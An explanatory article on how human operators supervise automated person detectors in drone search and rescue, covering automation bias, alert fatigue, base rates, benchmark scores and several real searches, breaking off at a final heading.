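# Human oversight of automated person detection in search and rescue: automation bias and alert fatigue

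## What does a person who supervises automated detection in a search do?

In search and rescue, automated person detection software, or a detector, marks possible people in thermal or visible-light images from drones and aircraft and gives each mark a confidence score. A human operator reviews the marks and decides which deserve a closer look, a second flight or a ground team. Agencies adopt this arrangement because one operator can review an area that a ground team would need days to walk, according to *AegisBench* (2026), a test of detectors under disaster conditions.

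The operator is there to catch the detector's mistakes but can also make mistakes. An operator who trusts the detector too much may send a team to a boulder that it marked as a person, or skip an image that shows the missing hiker because it has no mark. One who trusts it too little may dismiss the one correct mark. Few experiments have tested rescue operators using a person detector, so most of the evidence on these errors comes from simulated drone missions, baggage screening, radiology and air traffic control, where the images, pace and stakes differ.

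### From the call-out to the images

A search often begins with a call from the police. In Britain, the police send the missing person's details to volunteers' phones and name a meeting point, according to Ordnance Survey's *OS drones to aid Lowland Rescue in major searches for missing people*. Practice then varies between agencies, but Murphy and Manzini (2023) describe a typical sequence in *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue*. It is based on more than two dozen incidents in which their group, the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), took part.

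The agency in charge spends about an hour planning and dividing up the search area. Satellite images may be out of date, so a drone team often spends this hour making a quick, low-resolution map of trails, roads and vegetation. The map seldom shows the missing person unless they are in the open and wearing bright clothes. The crew then makes a hasty search, a fast flight with live video over the places where the person is most likely to be, along roads and pipelines, across open fields and around water. The pilot expects to see the person on the screen or later in a replay. Norwegian police begin in a similar way. Nilsen's *Norwegian Police Drone Search Techniques in SAR Operations* advises pilots to start with a quick scan in which they fly the drone to a high vantage point, rotate it on the spot and tilt the camera up and down.

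In the systematic search that follows, planners split the area into sectors, and the drone flies parallel lines over each one, usually on a programmed route with the camera pointing straight down. Crews can also use manual control, steering the aircraft or camera directly, for instance to look under a forest canopy from the side. The aim is a high probability of detection (POD), the chance that a search of an area finds the person if they are there. *How drones support mountain search and rescue teams* (O'Neill, 2024) describes, for Mountain Rescue England & Wales, a version in which the drone follows the slope of the terrain, photographs every point six to nine times, and covers a 500 by 500 metre square in 15 to 20 minutes.

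According to Murphy and Manzini, a wide-area aerial survey produces between 1,000 and 50,000 images, and someone has to examine each one. Rescuers call this job squinting. Trained team members do it on a large monitor in a tent or trailer at the base of operations. They look for a person who may be under a tree, covered in mud and leaves, or in an odd position because of broken bones. Assuming one minute per image, 1,000 images take about 17 hours and 50,000 take more than 800. Squinters may already be tired from the search, and they tend not to examine the whole image. When they find something, a ground team gets the coordinates.

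Time pressure varies during a search. An operator who watches live video on the first evening has to work quickly, but much of the image review in this account happens after the authorities have stopped and private teams have taken over, when everyone presumes the person dead.

### What the cameras record and what the detector adds

A visible-light camera records colour, contrast and shape. Shadows and weather can make a jacket far less distinct than searchers expect. Low-light versions keep colours visible at dusk or under a searchlight. A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, not their colour, so it works in darkness as well as in daylight. A person stands out when their skin or clothing differs in temperature from the background. Nilsen gives a range of 0 to 38 °C for exposed skin, and a sleeping bag or a heavy coat can hide most of a person's warmth. On a cool night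 after a sunny day, rocks and trees release stored heat and clutter the image. A dead body gradually takes on the temperature of its surroundings.

People are also small in these images. From 100 metres up, each pixel of a common 640 by 512 thermal sensor covers about 9 centimetres of ground, so a person's shoulders span five or six pixels and an adult lying down spans about 20. Crews therefore often use one camera to check the other. O'Neill recounts a search for a spaniel that went over a cliff in the Peak District. Ten minutes into a manual flight, a warm spot appeared on the thermal image, but the daylight zoom camera showed nothing there until the crew moved the drone and saw the dog behind a tree.

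A detector typically draws a box around each possible person and attaches a confidence score, commonly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the score above which it raises an alert, a mark sent to a person for a decision. Suppose a detector gives 0.82 to a hiker in a red jacket, 0.41 to a tree stump and 0.35 to a second hiker half under a spruce. With a threshold of 0.5, the operator sees one correct alert, but the second hiker is a detector miss, a person visible in the imagery whom the detector does not mark. With a threshold of 0.3, the operator sees alerts for both hikers and the stump. The alert for the stump is a false alert, because there is no person or relevant clue there.

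In this example, lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of visible people the detector marks, from 50% to 100%. It also lowers precision, the share of alerts that are correct, from 100% to 67%. Real searches are harder because prevalence, the share of images that contain the person sought, is low. A survey of several thousand images may show the person in two or three, or in none.

Some rescue software looks for unusual colours instead of human shapes, so it can mark a rucksack, a helmet or a piece of litter as readily as a body. The operator's task is much the same with either kind of software, since a person still has to judge every mark.

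### Live alerts, filters and second checks

A rescue team can place the detector at different points in this sequence, and the choice changes what the operator can still put right.

With live alerts, the detector runs and displays its marks while the drone is in the air. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) examines one such set-up, with detection on board the drone and verification on the ground. The operator has little time, because in the Norwegian scheme the camera sees a strip of ground about 60 metres long and the drone moves at 2 to 5 metres per second, so any one spot stays on the screen for roughly 12 to 30 seconds. The screen might resemble a display built for wildlife monitoring, where the software labels the behaviour of animals. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) describes annotated live video, a slider for setting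 the alert threshold, and warnings that step up from a yellow indicator to a chime and then to a flashing prompt.

A detector used as a filter scans the images after the flight and passes only the marked ones to a reviewer. Italian mountain rescuers used one this way in July 2025 to look for a climber who had disappeared on Monviso ten months earlier. Their drones took 2,600 images of 183 hectares in five hours, according to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*. The software marked several suspicious spots, including some red pixels. NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet* reports that the crew flew back to check the pixels, which turned out to be the man's helmet. O'Neill describes a similar case in Glencoe, Scotland, where software marked an anomaly after the first of 20 planned flights. Nobody could tell from the picture what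 it was, so the team sent a second drone to the coordinates and found the body of a missing walker. Both searches succeeded, and searches in which the marks led nowhere are less likely to reach the news.

The detector can also serve as a second check after people have looked. In April 2023 Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, went missing in the mountains of Nara, Japan. Private drone teams searched their imagery by eye and with colour-segmentation software but found no sign of her. Her family then asked CRASAR for help. Murphy and Manzini report that CRASAR turned the photographs and video into 18,759 images and that one detector cut these to 1,377, which people inspected by hand. Four of them went to the search teams. A different method, which looks for unusual colour spectra, left 5,234 images, but inspecting those turned up nothing to follow up. She was still missing when Murphy and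 Manzini wrote their paper. As of 2023 they knew of only three real incidents in which anyone had used computer vision to look for missing people in the wilderness, and it had found the person in only one, in Poland in 2021.

When the detector misses a person, the consequences depend on the arrangement. During a live flight, the operator can still notice the person on the video. In a second check, somebody has already looked at the images, so the detector can only add to what they found. But when the detector is used as a filter, no one sees the images it does not mark.

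### Two judgements and four outcomes

An operator has to judge whether each alert is right, and also whether to look where there is no alert, and how hard. The second judgement is easier to overlook because nothing on the screen prompts it. *AegisBench* found that in bad conditions detectors mostly fail by no longer marking a person at all, and much less by misplacing the box, so this judgement matters a good deal.

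Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, describes both judgements in terms of whether the image contains the person and whether the operator reports one.

| | Person in the image | No person in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Operator reports a person | Hit | False alarm |
| Operator reports nothing | Miss | Correct rejection |

These four outcomes describe the operator's decisions here. An operator who dismisses a false alert makes a correct rejection, and one who spots a person the detector missed scores a hit. The same table can also describe the detector alone, and its hit rate is then its recall.

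In the theory, the operator forms an impression of how strongly something in the image resembles a person, and reports a person whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off, the response criterion. (A detector's threshold does the same job.) Sensitivity, written d', is the operator's ability to tell images with a person from images without one. More exactly, it is the distance between the average impressions that the two kinds of image produce, in units of standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, in which H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve:

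d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The second quantity, c, gives the position of the criterion. It is zero when the operator favours neither answer, negative when the operator leans towards "person", and positive when the operator leans towards "nothing there". In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, an observer has a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. The z values are 1.50 and −0.50, so d' is 2.00 and c is −0.50. This observer tells the two kinds of image apart fairly well and says "person" readily. The measures fully separate sensitivity from bias only if the impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the equal spread is often doubtful.

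Suppose now that the observer's hit rate falls to 69 per cent. If false alarms have also fallen, to about 7 per cent, d' is still 2.00 and the observer has only become stricter (c is now +0.50). If false alarms have stayed at 31 per cent, d' has halved to 1.00 and the observer has become worse at telling people from background. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) argues that, in long watches for rare targets, the hit rate alone cannot show which change has happened. Even the two rates together cannot show this if the observer raised almost no false alarms to begin with.

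The criterion is partly the observer's choice. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that observers can adjust it to the consequences of hits and false alarms. In a search, a miss may mean a death, while a false alarm means an unnecessary flight or walk, so it makes sense to report doubtful shapes, at least until the teams run short of people and batteries. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that radiologists facing the same problem learned to examine all X-rays with a lenient criterion and then re-examine the positive ones with a strict one. Using a detector with a low threshold and having a careful person review its detections resembles this procedure, except that the radiologists saw every image themselves.

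### Names for the ways of responding

Researchers on warning systems distinguish two responses that people usually group together as "trust". Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls them compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting on an alert, as the Glencoe team did when it sent a second drone to the marked spot. Reliance means assuming that nothing is there when no alert appears, as a squinter does when moving straight past every image without a box. Neither is an error in itself, and both save time when the detector is good. A team that uses the detector as a filter has committed itself to reliance before the review begins.

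Automation bias is giving an automated cue more weight than its accuracy warrants. It can lead an operator to accept a wrong alert or to leave an area unchecked because the system raised no alert there. For example, an operator might report a sun-warmed rock as a casualty because the detector scored it 0.9, even though the visible-light image shows a rock. Alert fatigue reduces compliance with alerts. After many false or unimportant ones, operators respond more slowly, less carefully or not at all. An operator who has opened forty marks on rocks and sheep may close the next one without zooming in, even though it marks a hiker.

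### Who holds these roles

*Understanding Human Decision-Making when Controlling UAVs in a Search and Rescue Application* (Hart, Banks and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical drone team as a pilot, a sensor operator who analyses the imagery, and a supervisor. It adds that researchers have paid much more attention to flying than to the sensor operator's work. Many crews are smaller. In the Norwegian police, a search coordinator assigns tasks to the drone pilot, who flies and searches the screen at the same time. Nilsen reports that trainees found it hard to follow a flight pattern while staying vigilant. After a survey flight, the person analysing the imagery may be a "squinter" at the base who never touches the controls.

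Hart, Steane and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Decision Ladder to Understand Human Decision-Making Processes*, interviewed five volunteers from mountain rescue teams in England, Scotland and Wales about a hypothetical search in a national park. When the camera operator ("payload operator" in the paper) sees something, the team first compares it with what it knows about the missing person. A sighting many kilometres from the last known position is probably irrelevant if the person is elderly. The team also judges size, shape and movement against the surrounding trees and terrain. Meanwhile, the camera operator helps the pilot watch the battery. The search manager, who directs the whole effort from a control vehicle, then decides whether to fly closer or redirect other teams. That decision depends on the case, since a drone's noise may frighten a vulnerable person into hiding.

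The interviewers also asked how the volunteers would use a confidence estimate from image-classification software. The volunteers indicated that they would probably look for corroboration before accepting an automated finding. Hart and colleagues nevertheless expect that automated marks could let a team go straight from the alert to the next task without assessing the alert first. That would save minutes when the alert is right, but it would also remove the step that catches wrong alerts. The interviews covered only five people describing an imagined search, so they cannot show whether volunteers would still look for corroboration after several hours of real alerts.

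## How often are the alerts wrong, and why?

In a large search, nearly all alerts are wrong, even with a good detector, mainly because the missing person appears in so few of the images.

### Two images in ten thousand

Suppose a drone survey produces 10,000 images, two of which show the missing person. The detector has a recall of 85 per cent, so it marks an average of 1.7 of those two images. It also raises a false alert on 5 per cent of the other 9,998, or about 500. The operator then has about 502 marked images to check, of which about 0.3 per cent show the person (the detector's precision). Even if the detector has marked both images of the person, an operator who opens the marked images in random order will see an average of about 167 wrong ones before the first right one.

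In general, if r is recall, p is prevalence and f is the share of empty images that raise a false alert:

precision = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

When p is very small, this is close to rp / f. Better recall therefore barely improves precision, and even a detector that never missed the person would have a precision of only 0.4 per cent here. Reducing false alerts helps much more. If f falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent, about 50 false alerts remain and precision rises tenfold to 3.3 per cent, but the operator still has to reject about 29 alerts for every correct one. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could raise a false alert on only one or two of the 10,000 images.

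The calculation assumes that the images are independent, which gives a chance of about 98 per cent of marking the person at least once. But overlapping photographs show the person under the same branch from nearly the same angle, so a detector that misses the person in one will often miss them in the other, and the true chance is between 85 and 98 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the drone photographed the person at all. Many search sectors are empty, and every alert there is false however good the detector is.

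The drop from 5 to 0.5 per cent was based on a better detector, one with fewer false alerts at the same recall. A rescue team can't get that by raising the threshold, because the detector would then also miss more people. The figures below are invented but show the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Recall | Empty images with a false alert | Images of the person marked, on average (out of 2) | False alerts | Precision |
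|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 1.2 | 50 | 2.3% |
| Middle | 85% | 5% | 1.7 | 500 | 0.3% |
| Low | 95% | 15% | 1.9 | 1,500 | 0.1% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle detects the person in 0.5 more images, on average, but adds 450 false alerts. Lowering it again, from middle to low, detects the person in only 0.2 more images and adds another 1,000 false alerts. Each further gain in recall therefore brings more false alerts. The low threshold may still be worth using when a miss could mean a death, provided someone has time to check 1,500 marks carefully.

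The high share of unmarked images that are empty can be falsely reassuring, because almost every image in this survey is empty. At the middle threshold, about 9,500 images have no alert, and on average 0.3 of those show the person, so any one unmarked image has a 99.997 per cent chance of being empty. Software that never raised an alert would still be right about 99.98 per cent of the images. A team that wants to know what it may have missed needs the detector's recall instead.

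### Why benchmark precision does not carry over

Developers usually measure detectors on benchmarks, collections of images in which someone has already drawn a box around every person. Most benchmark images contain people, because a detector learns little about what people look like from images without them. Suppose the same detector as before, with a recall of 85 per cent and false alerts on 5 per cent of empty images, is tested on 10,000 images, of which 8,000 contain a person. It produces 6,800 correct alerts and 100 false ones. Its precision is now 98.6 per cent, higher than before only because the prevalence is higher.

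Even in datasets built for rescue work, a large share of the images contain people. *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions* (Büttner, Führer and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,788 thermal training images, of which 28.5 per cent contain nobody. Its separate test set, taken from real operations and from exercises with rescue organisations, has 2,643 marked people in 1,988 images, or an average of 1.3 per image. Useful images are far rarer in a survey that has only one or two among several thousand.

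Confidence scores can mislead for the same reason. Suppose the developers adjusted a detector's scores on a test set in which half the images contained a person, so that 90 per cent of the images with a score of 0.9 really did. A score of 0.9 multiplies the odds that an image contains a person by nine. In the survey above, it would raise those odds from 2 to 9,998 to 18 to 9,998, a probability of only about 0.2 per cent. An operator who reads "0.9" as "almost certainly a person" is making a reasonable mistake, since that is what the score meant on the test set.

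The images in research collections also differ from those in real searches. Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, examined the three main collections for wilderness search, SARD, HERIDAL and WiSARD. The people in them often wear bright, clean clothes, stand in the open or on trails, and hold drone controllers. Missing people are often muddy, and they tend to seek shelter and move to lower ground. Some collections leave out rucksacks and stray clothing, or include them as examples of what the detector should ignore, although a search team would want to see them. Büttner and colleagues found that people in WiSARD take up 6.8 per cent of the image height on average, compared with 2.0 per cent in their own test set. Such differences can lower recall and raise the false-alert rate, so a detector may do worse in the field than its test results suggest,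 even after correcting for prevalence.

### Detector scores, old and new

Researchers often summarize a detector's accuracy in one number, average precision. To compute it, they lower the threshold step by step, record precision at each level of recall, and average the results. A perfect detector scores 1, or 100 if the score is a percentage. Under the common "mAP50" rule, a detector's box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

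The best detectors that Büttner and colleagues tested on thermal images in 2026 were two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. They reached an mAP50 of 0.55 after training on the new thermal collection. Without that collection, the best score was 0.31, from a different type of detector trained on an older set of images. The new data helped in most cases, but two of the five detector types did slightly better with older collections.

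A score of 0.55 does not mean that the detector found 55 per cent of the people, and the scoring is stricter than a search requires. The average person in the test images is about 10 pixels high and 8 wide. If the detector draws a box of the right size but places it two pixels too far right and two pixels too low, the overlap is only 43 per cent, and the benchmark counts both a false alert and a miss. An operator would still see the person immediately. Even so, the scores are low for images that resemble real operations, and human reviewers did better on those images.

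Researchers have been testing detection on the HERIDAL collection of visible-light images for longer. The table lists some of the results that Manzini and Murphy compiled, with their publication years. The last column is calculated from the precision.

| Detector | Year | Precision | Recall | False alerts per correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-shift segmentation (groups pixels by colour) | 2010 | 18.7% | 74.7% | 4.3 |
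| Faster R-CNN | 2018 | 67.3% | 88.3% | 0.5 |
| SSD | 2020 | 4.3% | 94.4% | 22 |
| Two-stage multimodel network | 2020 | 68.9% | 94.7% | 0.5 |
| YOLOv5m | 2021 | 79.7% | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| AIR | 2022 | 90.1% | 86.1% | 0.1 |
| EfficientDET, trained by Manzini and Murphy | 2023 | 78.6% | 84.0% | 0.3 |

The detectors improved over these years mainly in precision, while recall had been fairly high since 2018. But the rows in the table are hard to compare. Authors rarely report their thresholds, and the SSD result, with 94 per cent recall and 22 false alerts for each correct one, looks like the result of a very low threshold. Scores also depend on the scoring rule. On the same test images, Manzini and Murphy's detector has an average precision of 80.1 under the general-purpose rule used for the table and 91.5 under a rule that other researchers proposed for search and rescue.

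### What resembles a person and what hides one

Thermal and visible-light cameras produce different errors, which is one reason why crews check one against the other.

| Camera | Mistaken for a person | Can hide a person |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal | Sun-warmed rocks and stony ground, animals, vehicles | Ground as warm as the body, heavy clothing, tree canopy, too few pixels |
| Visible light | Branches, rocks, bushes, colour fringes near the edge of a photograph | Tree canopy, mud, an unusual posture, shade, too few pixels |

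In summer, a person can be almost the same temperature as the ground. Büttner and colleagues show a summer scene with temperatures from 14.5 to 46 °C, in which some surfaces are hotter than a human body. A person there may look like another patch of moderately warm ground, or even a cool spot among hot stones. In their winter example, temperatures range only from 0 to 20 °C, and a warm body is easy to see.

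The way software turns temperatures into shades of grey can make this worse. Büttner and colleagues gave the coldest point in each image the value 0 and the hottest 255, and spread the other temperatures evenly between them, so one very hot rock can reduce the contrast of everything else in the picture. A 3 °C difference between a person and the ground covers about 24 shades in the summer scene and about 38 in the winter scene.

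When temperature is no longer a reliable guide, the detector has to rely on shape. But when a person is only 10 pixels high, an arm may be one pixel wide, and someone curled up on the ground can look much like a sheep or a boulder. Büttner and colleagues therefore collected images at up to 2,048 by 1,536 pixels, about ten times as many as the 640 by 512 cameras that rescue drones usually carry. They could not trigger their camera remotely on a drone, so they took the images by hand from cable cars, towers and bridges. They asked volunteers to lie in the positions of injured climbers.

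Visible-light images give detectors more detail, but many natural shapes resemble limbs and torsos. In the Japanese search described below, tree branches and rocks were the most common false alerts. The detector also sometimes marked red and green fringes near the edges of photographs, which appear because a lens doesn't focus all colours at exactly the same point. Manzini and Murphy presume that the fringes' colouring caused the error.

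Tree canopy hides people from both kinds of camera, and software cannot mark what the camera did not record. In the dense forest of Nara, the drone teams used photographs from straight above mainly for river beds, farmland and trails. In other areas there, they flew low, under the treetops, with the camera pointing to the side. People in these images appear at many different sizes and angles, which makes detection even harder for the software.

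Some alerts are correct but useless. If the system marks a member of the search party, for example, somebody has to recognise the searcher before moving on. Alerts on animals are harder to classify as correct or wrong. Kobalenko's *In First-of-Its-Kind Rescue, AI Drone Finds Lost Hikers in Australian Park* reports that the Australian system discussed below can distinguish people from animals, vehicles and other heat sources. Al Jazeera's Arabic-language *شاهد.. طائرة ذكاء اصطناعي تنقذ رجلين ضلا في جبال أستراليا خلال ساعات* reports that it alerts operators to people, vehicles, vessels and moving animals. These accounts can both be true if the alert comes with a label. The operator then has to trust the label as well as the mark, and could easily dismiss a crawling person labelled "animal".

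### The search for Patricia Wu-Murad

The 2023 search in Nara is the best-documented case of a detector that did well on a benchmark and badly in the field. Over about three weeks, drone teams collected 128 photographs and 243 videos. Manzini and Murphy took two frames from every second of video, which gave them 18,759 images in all, and applied two methods to the images.

One of them, the RX spectral classifier, marks pixels whose colour differs strongly from the rest of the image, whether or not they show a person. Manzini and Murphy resized every image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and set a strict cut-off, so that chance alone should mark only one pixel in 10,000. But an image of that size has more than a million pixels, so about 100 would pass the cut-off even if the picture contained nothing unusual. This is the base-rate problem again, within a single image. Almost every image contained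 marked pixels, and no one had time to check all 18,759 images.

The researchers grouped neighbouring marked pixels into clusters. They ignored clusters of fewer than 209 pixels, then dropped every image with no remaining clusters or more than four. This left 5,234 images, 28 per cent of the total. People reviewed all of them and passed none on to the search team. These rules made the review possible, but they may also have removed something useful. A glove or a distant person could easily be smaller than 209 pixels, an area of roughly 14 by 15.

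The other method was the EfficientDET detector in the table above. The researchers rushed to run an early version so that they had something to share with the search teams. It marked 1,522 images at a threshold of 0.5. A version with about twice as much training marked 1,377 at a threshold of 0.6, about 7 per cent of the total. Reviewers looked at all the images in both sets and forwarded four. None of the four appears to show a person, but each shows something unusual that the reviewers could not explain.

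The extra training raised the detector's average precision on HERIDAL from 61 to 92, but in Nara it reduced the number of marked images by only a tenth, and the higher threshold may account for part of that reduction. The detector frequently marked bushes, rocks and branches, and it routinely missed members of the search team who were visible in the images.

Those missed searchers are the only direct evidence on recall in this case. Nobody found Wu-Murad in the imagery, so it is impossible to tell whether the detector missed her or the drones never photographed her. Recall affects whether the same images are worth reviewing again. Suppose the team had initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that she was visible in the images. If recall was 85 per cent and reviewers recognised every correct mark, finding nothing would lower that chance to 13 per cent, and the team could reasonably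 move on. If recall was 30 per cent, the chance would still be 41 per cent, and a second review would make sense. Because the detector overlooked searchers in plain view, the lower recall figure seems the safer assumption.

### Three searches that ended in a find

The 2021 Polish search in the Beskid Niski mountains was for a 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease who had suffered a stroke and had difficulty moving. He spent more than 24 hours outdoors. *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System* (Niedzielski, Jurecka and colleagues, 2021) lists seven drone flights. The first three, flown in the early morning without a detector, found nothing. On the next four, the crew took 782 photographs from almost directly overhead and ran them through SARUAV, a program that marks possible people. An analyst then checked the marks.

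| Flight | Images | Marks | Analyst's time | Man found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB2 | 133 | 4 | 16 s | No |
| RGB3 | 121 | 32 | 2 min 15 s | Yes |
| RGB4 | 308 | 22 | 1 min 44 s | No |
| RGB5 | 220 | 23 | 2 min 2 s | No |

The analyst spent just over six minutes on 81 marks, less than five seconds on each. The three flights that did not find the man produced 49 marks in 661 images, about 7 for every 100. That is close to the share of images that the later detector marked in Nara, although the software and terrain were different. In the set that showed the man, between 1 and 32 of the marks may have been on him, because overlapping photographs can show the same person several times. Precision for the whole search was therefore between 1 and 40 per cent.

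Even the lower figure is better than the 0.3 per cent in the opening example, mainly because the flights covered a small area. One image of the man among 782 is already a prevalence about six times as high as two in 10,000. Planning that directs the drone to the right hillside therefore improves precision without any change to the detector.

The software's part in the timing is less clear. SARUAV marked the man at 18:21, four and a half hours after the crew first started the program. He was in photographs from a flight logged at 13:26. Copying, processing and checking all four sets of photographs took a total of 28 minutes' work, so most of the delay must have come from something other than the software or the analyst's review.

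Niedzielski and colleagues also list ten other flights, on which the software marked 67 of 70 people, or 96 per cent. Those flights had about one person for every ten images. The result suggests high recall, at least for that mix of fields and hills, but estimating precision would also require the number of false alerts.

In the 2025 search on Monviso, the software had to find an object. Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old surgeon, had been missing for ten months and was almost certainly dead, so a thermal camera would have been little help. Helicopters, drones and dogs had searched the mountain in September and October 2024 until snow stopped them. ExplorersWeb reports that the Italian rescue corps had spent a year and a half improving its software to recognise colours and shapes, and that the program went through the 2,600 new images in one afternoon.

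The software produced a list of "suspicious spots", which the crew then had to identify. Rain and fog delayed this. According to NDTV, the drone pilot Saverio Isola told Wired that the team got up at four in the morning to reach a distant point with a good view of the gully where the red pixels were. After the drone confirmed that the pixels were a helmet, the team sent photographs and measurements to the coordination centre, which dispatched a helicopter. Ivaldo was lying face down at 3,150 metres with the helmet still on his head. Each such check takes far more work than a glance at a screen, so the number of suspicious spots matters a great deal, but neither NDTV nor ExplorersWeb gives it.

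In June 2026, two hikers got lost near the Dead Horse Gap track in Kosciuszko National Park in New South Wales, Australia. According to Fire and Rescue NSW (2026), a drone crew began a grid search as darkness fell. The software identified the pair in the bush, and the crew zoomed in with the thermal camera to confirm the find while the hikers signalled with a red light on a mobile phone. The operator then switched on the drone's spotlight to guide the ground team, which still needed about four hours to reach them, according to the drone news site DroneXL.

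The 35 per cent figure in coverage of this rescue is a confidence score for one object, though readers could easily mistake it for the system's accuracy. It comes from Inspector Phillip Eberle of the fire service, whom DroneXL quotes from the Canberra outlet Region Media. To explain how the software works, he used the example of an object that it gives "a 35 per cent chance of being human". The figure does not mean that 35 per cent of the system's alerts are correct or that it finds 35 per cent of missing people. Fire and Rescue NSW does not mention the figure in its own account.

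Eberle said that if the team required a score of 100 per cent, the software would not pick the object up. DroneXL infers that the agency deliberately keeps the threshold low and lets the pilot sort out the false alarms, which fits Eberle's description of the pilot flying over to "double-check" each mark. Even if 35 per cent is read as the probability that a single object is a person, it could be trusted only if someone had counted how many objects with that score on the agency's own flights turned out to be people.

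### Why successes cannot give an error rate

People checked the alerts in all four searches, and in three of them one alert led to the missing person. These cases can't tell us how often detectors succeed, because successful rescues almost always make the news, while detailed accounts of failures, like Manzini and Murphy's, are unusual.

Suppose rescue teams use two detectors, one with a recall of 90 per cent and one with 30 per cent, in 50 searches each, and the person is visible in one image per search. The better detector marks the person 45 times and the worse one 15 times. If newspapers report only the finds, every article about either detector describes a correct alert. The worse detector gets fewer articles, but readers can't infer much from that unless they also know how many times teams used it.

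Most of these stories also leave out false alerts. DroneXL asks for the Kosciuszko system's hit rates, false-positive counts and time from launch to first alert, none of which appear in the agency's release. A rescue can also make the software look better than it is when the person is easy to spot. Ivaldo's red helmet stood out against the grey mountain, and the hikers in Kosciuszko were awake and waving a light. DroneXL notes that the Kosciuszko rescue doesn't show how the system would perform with someone unconscious or hypothermic.

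Misses are the hardest errors to count because a team that finds no one can't tell whether it overlooked the person in its images or searched the wrong area. It can find out only if someone later finds the person in a place the drone had photographed and then rechecks the images.

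## How well do people find a missing person in imagery without alerts?

In a Norwegian field trial, trained aircrews found about 85 per cent of the people in their search areas, but just over 70 per cent of those in dense forest. In a separate experiment, people who reviewed drone photographs without a detector found 66 per cent. To be worth using, a detector has to improve on results like these, which are probably optimistic because the exercises had far more people to find than a real search does.

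### Twelve professional crews in Norway

In October 2024, six helicopter crews and six drone teams searched three areas in Rogaland for volunteers who stayed still at set positions. *Beyond Platform Type* (Nilsen, Størdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, SAVIOUR 2024. Its 48 search flights, most with five or six people to find, gave 251 chances to detect someone. The crews used their usual methods, did not know how many people were there, and reported each find by radio. POD here is the share of people in the area that a crew found.

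| Search area | Helicopters: average POD (flights) | Drones: average POD (flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Open pasture, 0.61 km² | 83% (6) | 93% (5) |
| Mixed woodland, 0.22 km² | 94% (7) | 96% (11) |
| Dense spruce forest, 0.11 km² | 71% (7) | 73% (12) |
| All areas | 83% (20) | 86% (28) |

Crews found everyone on 26 of the 48 flights and at least one person on each of the others. The difference between helicopters and drones is small enough to be due to chance. Vegetation made a clearer difference. With the type of aircraft held constant, POD was 16 percentage points lower in the spruce forest than on the pasture and 23 points lower than in the mixed woodland. The averages for the spruce forest are imprecise because results there varied so much between flights. Their margin of error is roughly 16 points either way for drones and 30 for helicopters.

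Helicopter crews found their fourth person about 17 minutes sooner than drone teams, after allowing for vegetation and tactics. Crews of either kind who began with a quick sweep from high up found their fourth person about 13 minutes sooner than those who went straight to a systematic search. But helicopter crews chose the sweep more often, and strong winds slowed the drones more than the helicopters, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of aircraft, tactics and wind.

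The conditions favoured the searchers. The air was between 9 and 15 °C, so warm bodies stood out on a thermal camera, although sun-warmed rocks caused some clutter on the last day. Each volunteer wore a bright, identifiable hat and T-shirt over their outdoor clothes. The five volunteers in the spruce forest amounted to nearly 50 people per square kilometre, whereas a real search may involve one person in several square kilometres. Nilsen and colleagues suspect that crews tried harder than they would on a routine mission, and that a few finds may be the same person counted twice.

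Only one drone team used a detector, with an extra operator watching its output on a separate computer. Nilsen and colleagues did not analyse the detector's effect, because one team is too few. The drone average includes that team's flights, so this baseline is not entirely free of alerts.

### Reviewing photographs after the flight

Unlike the Norwegian crews, who could turn the aircraft round or zoom in when something looked odd, a squinter at the base has only the photographs. Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues (2020), in *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS*, tested this task in four simulated searches in rocky, scrubby parts of Herzegovina. They matched the volunteers' clothes, poses and hiding places to records of real missing people, and photographed the ground from 50 metres up. The four sets had 203 photographs, and 23 of these showed a total of 31 people.

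Forty-eight participants, from qualified search experts to ordinary team members, each reviewed two sets of images with a detector's marks and two without. They could zoom in and return to earlier images. The detector's precision in the table is based on its 28 correct and 370 false alerts.

| Who examined the photographs | Recall | Precision | Average time per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without a detector | 66% | 53% | 25 min |
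| People shown the detector's marks | 72% | 46% | 18.5 min |
| Detector alone | 90% | 7% | Under a second per image |

The detector found more people than the average searcher, and Gotovac and colleagues conclude that it does better. But it also made 370 wrong marks across all four sets, whereas a person working alone at 66 per cent recall and 53 per cent precision would have made roughly 18. The reviewers might have found more people too if they had marked every doubtful shape. The comparison therefore shows that the thresholds for marking were very different, but not whether the detector or the searcher is better at telling people from other objects.

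The detector marked at least 90 per cent of the volunteers, but reviewers who saw its marks found only 72 per cent, so they must have overlooked or dismissed at least one correct mark in five. They also looked less carefully elsewhere. Only 19 per cent of them found one man whom the detector had missed, compared with 44 per cent of reviewers who saw no marks. About 24 people saw each version, so part of this difference could be chance.

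Individual reviewers varied widely. Some quickly found everyone, while others took much longer and found less than a fifth. The qualified experts did much better than the average team member. The average of 66 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how well any one reviewer will do.

### Who gets overlooked

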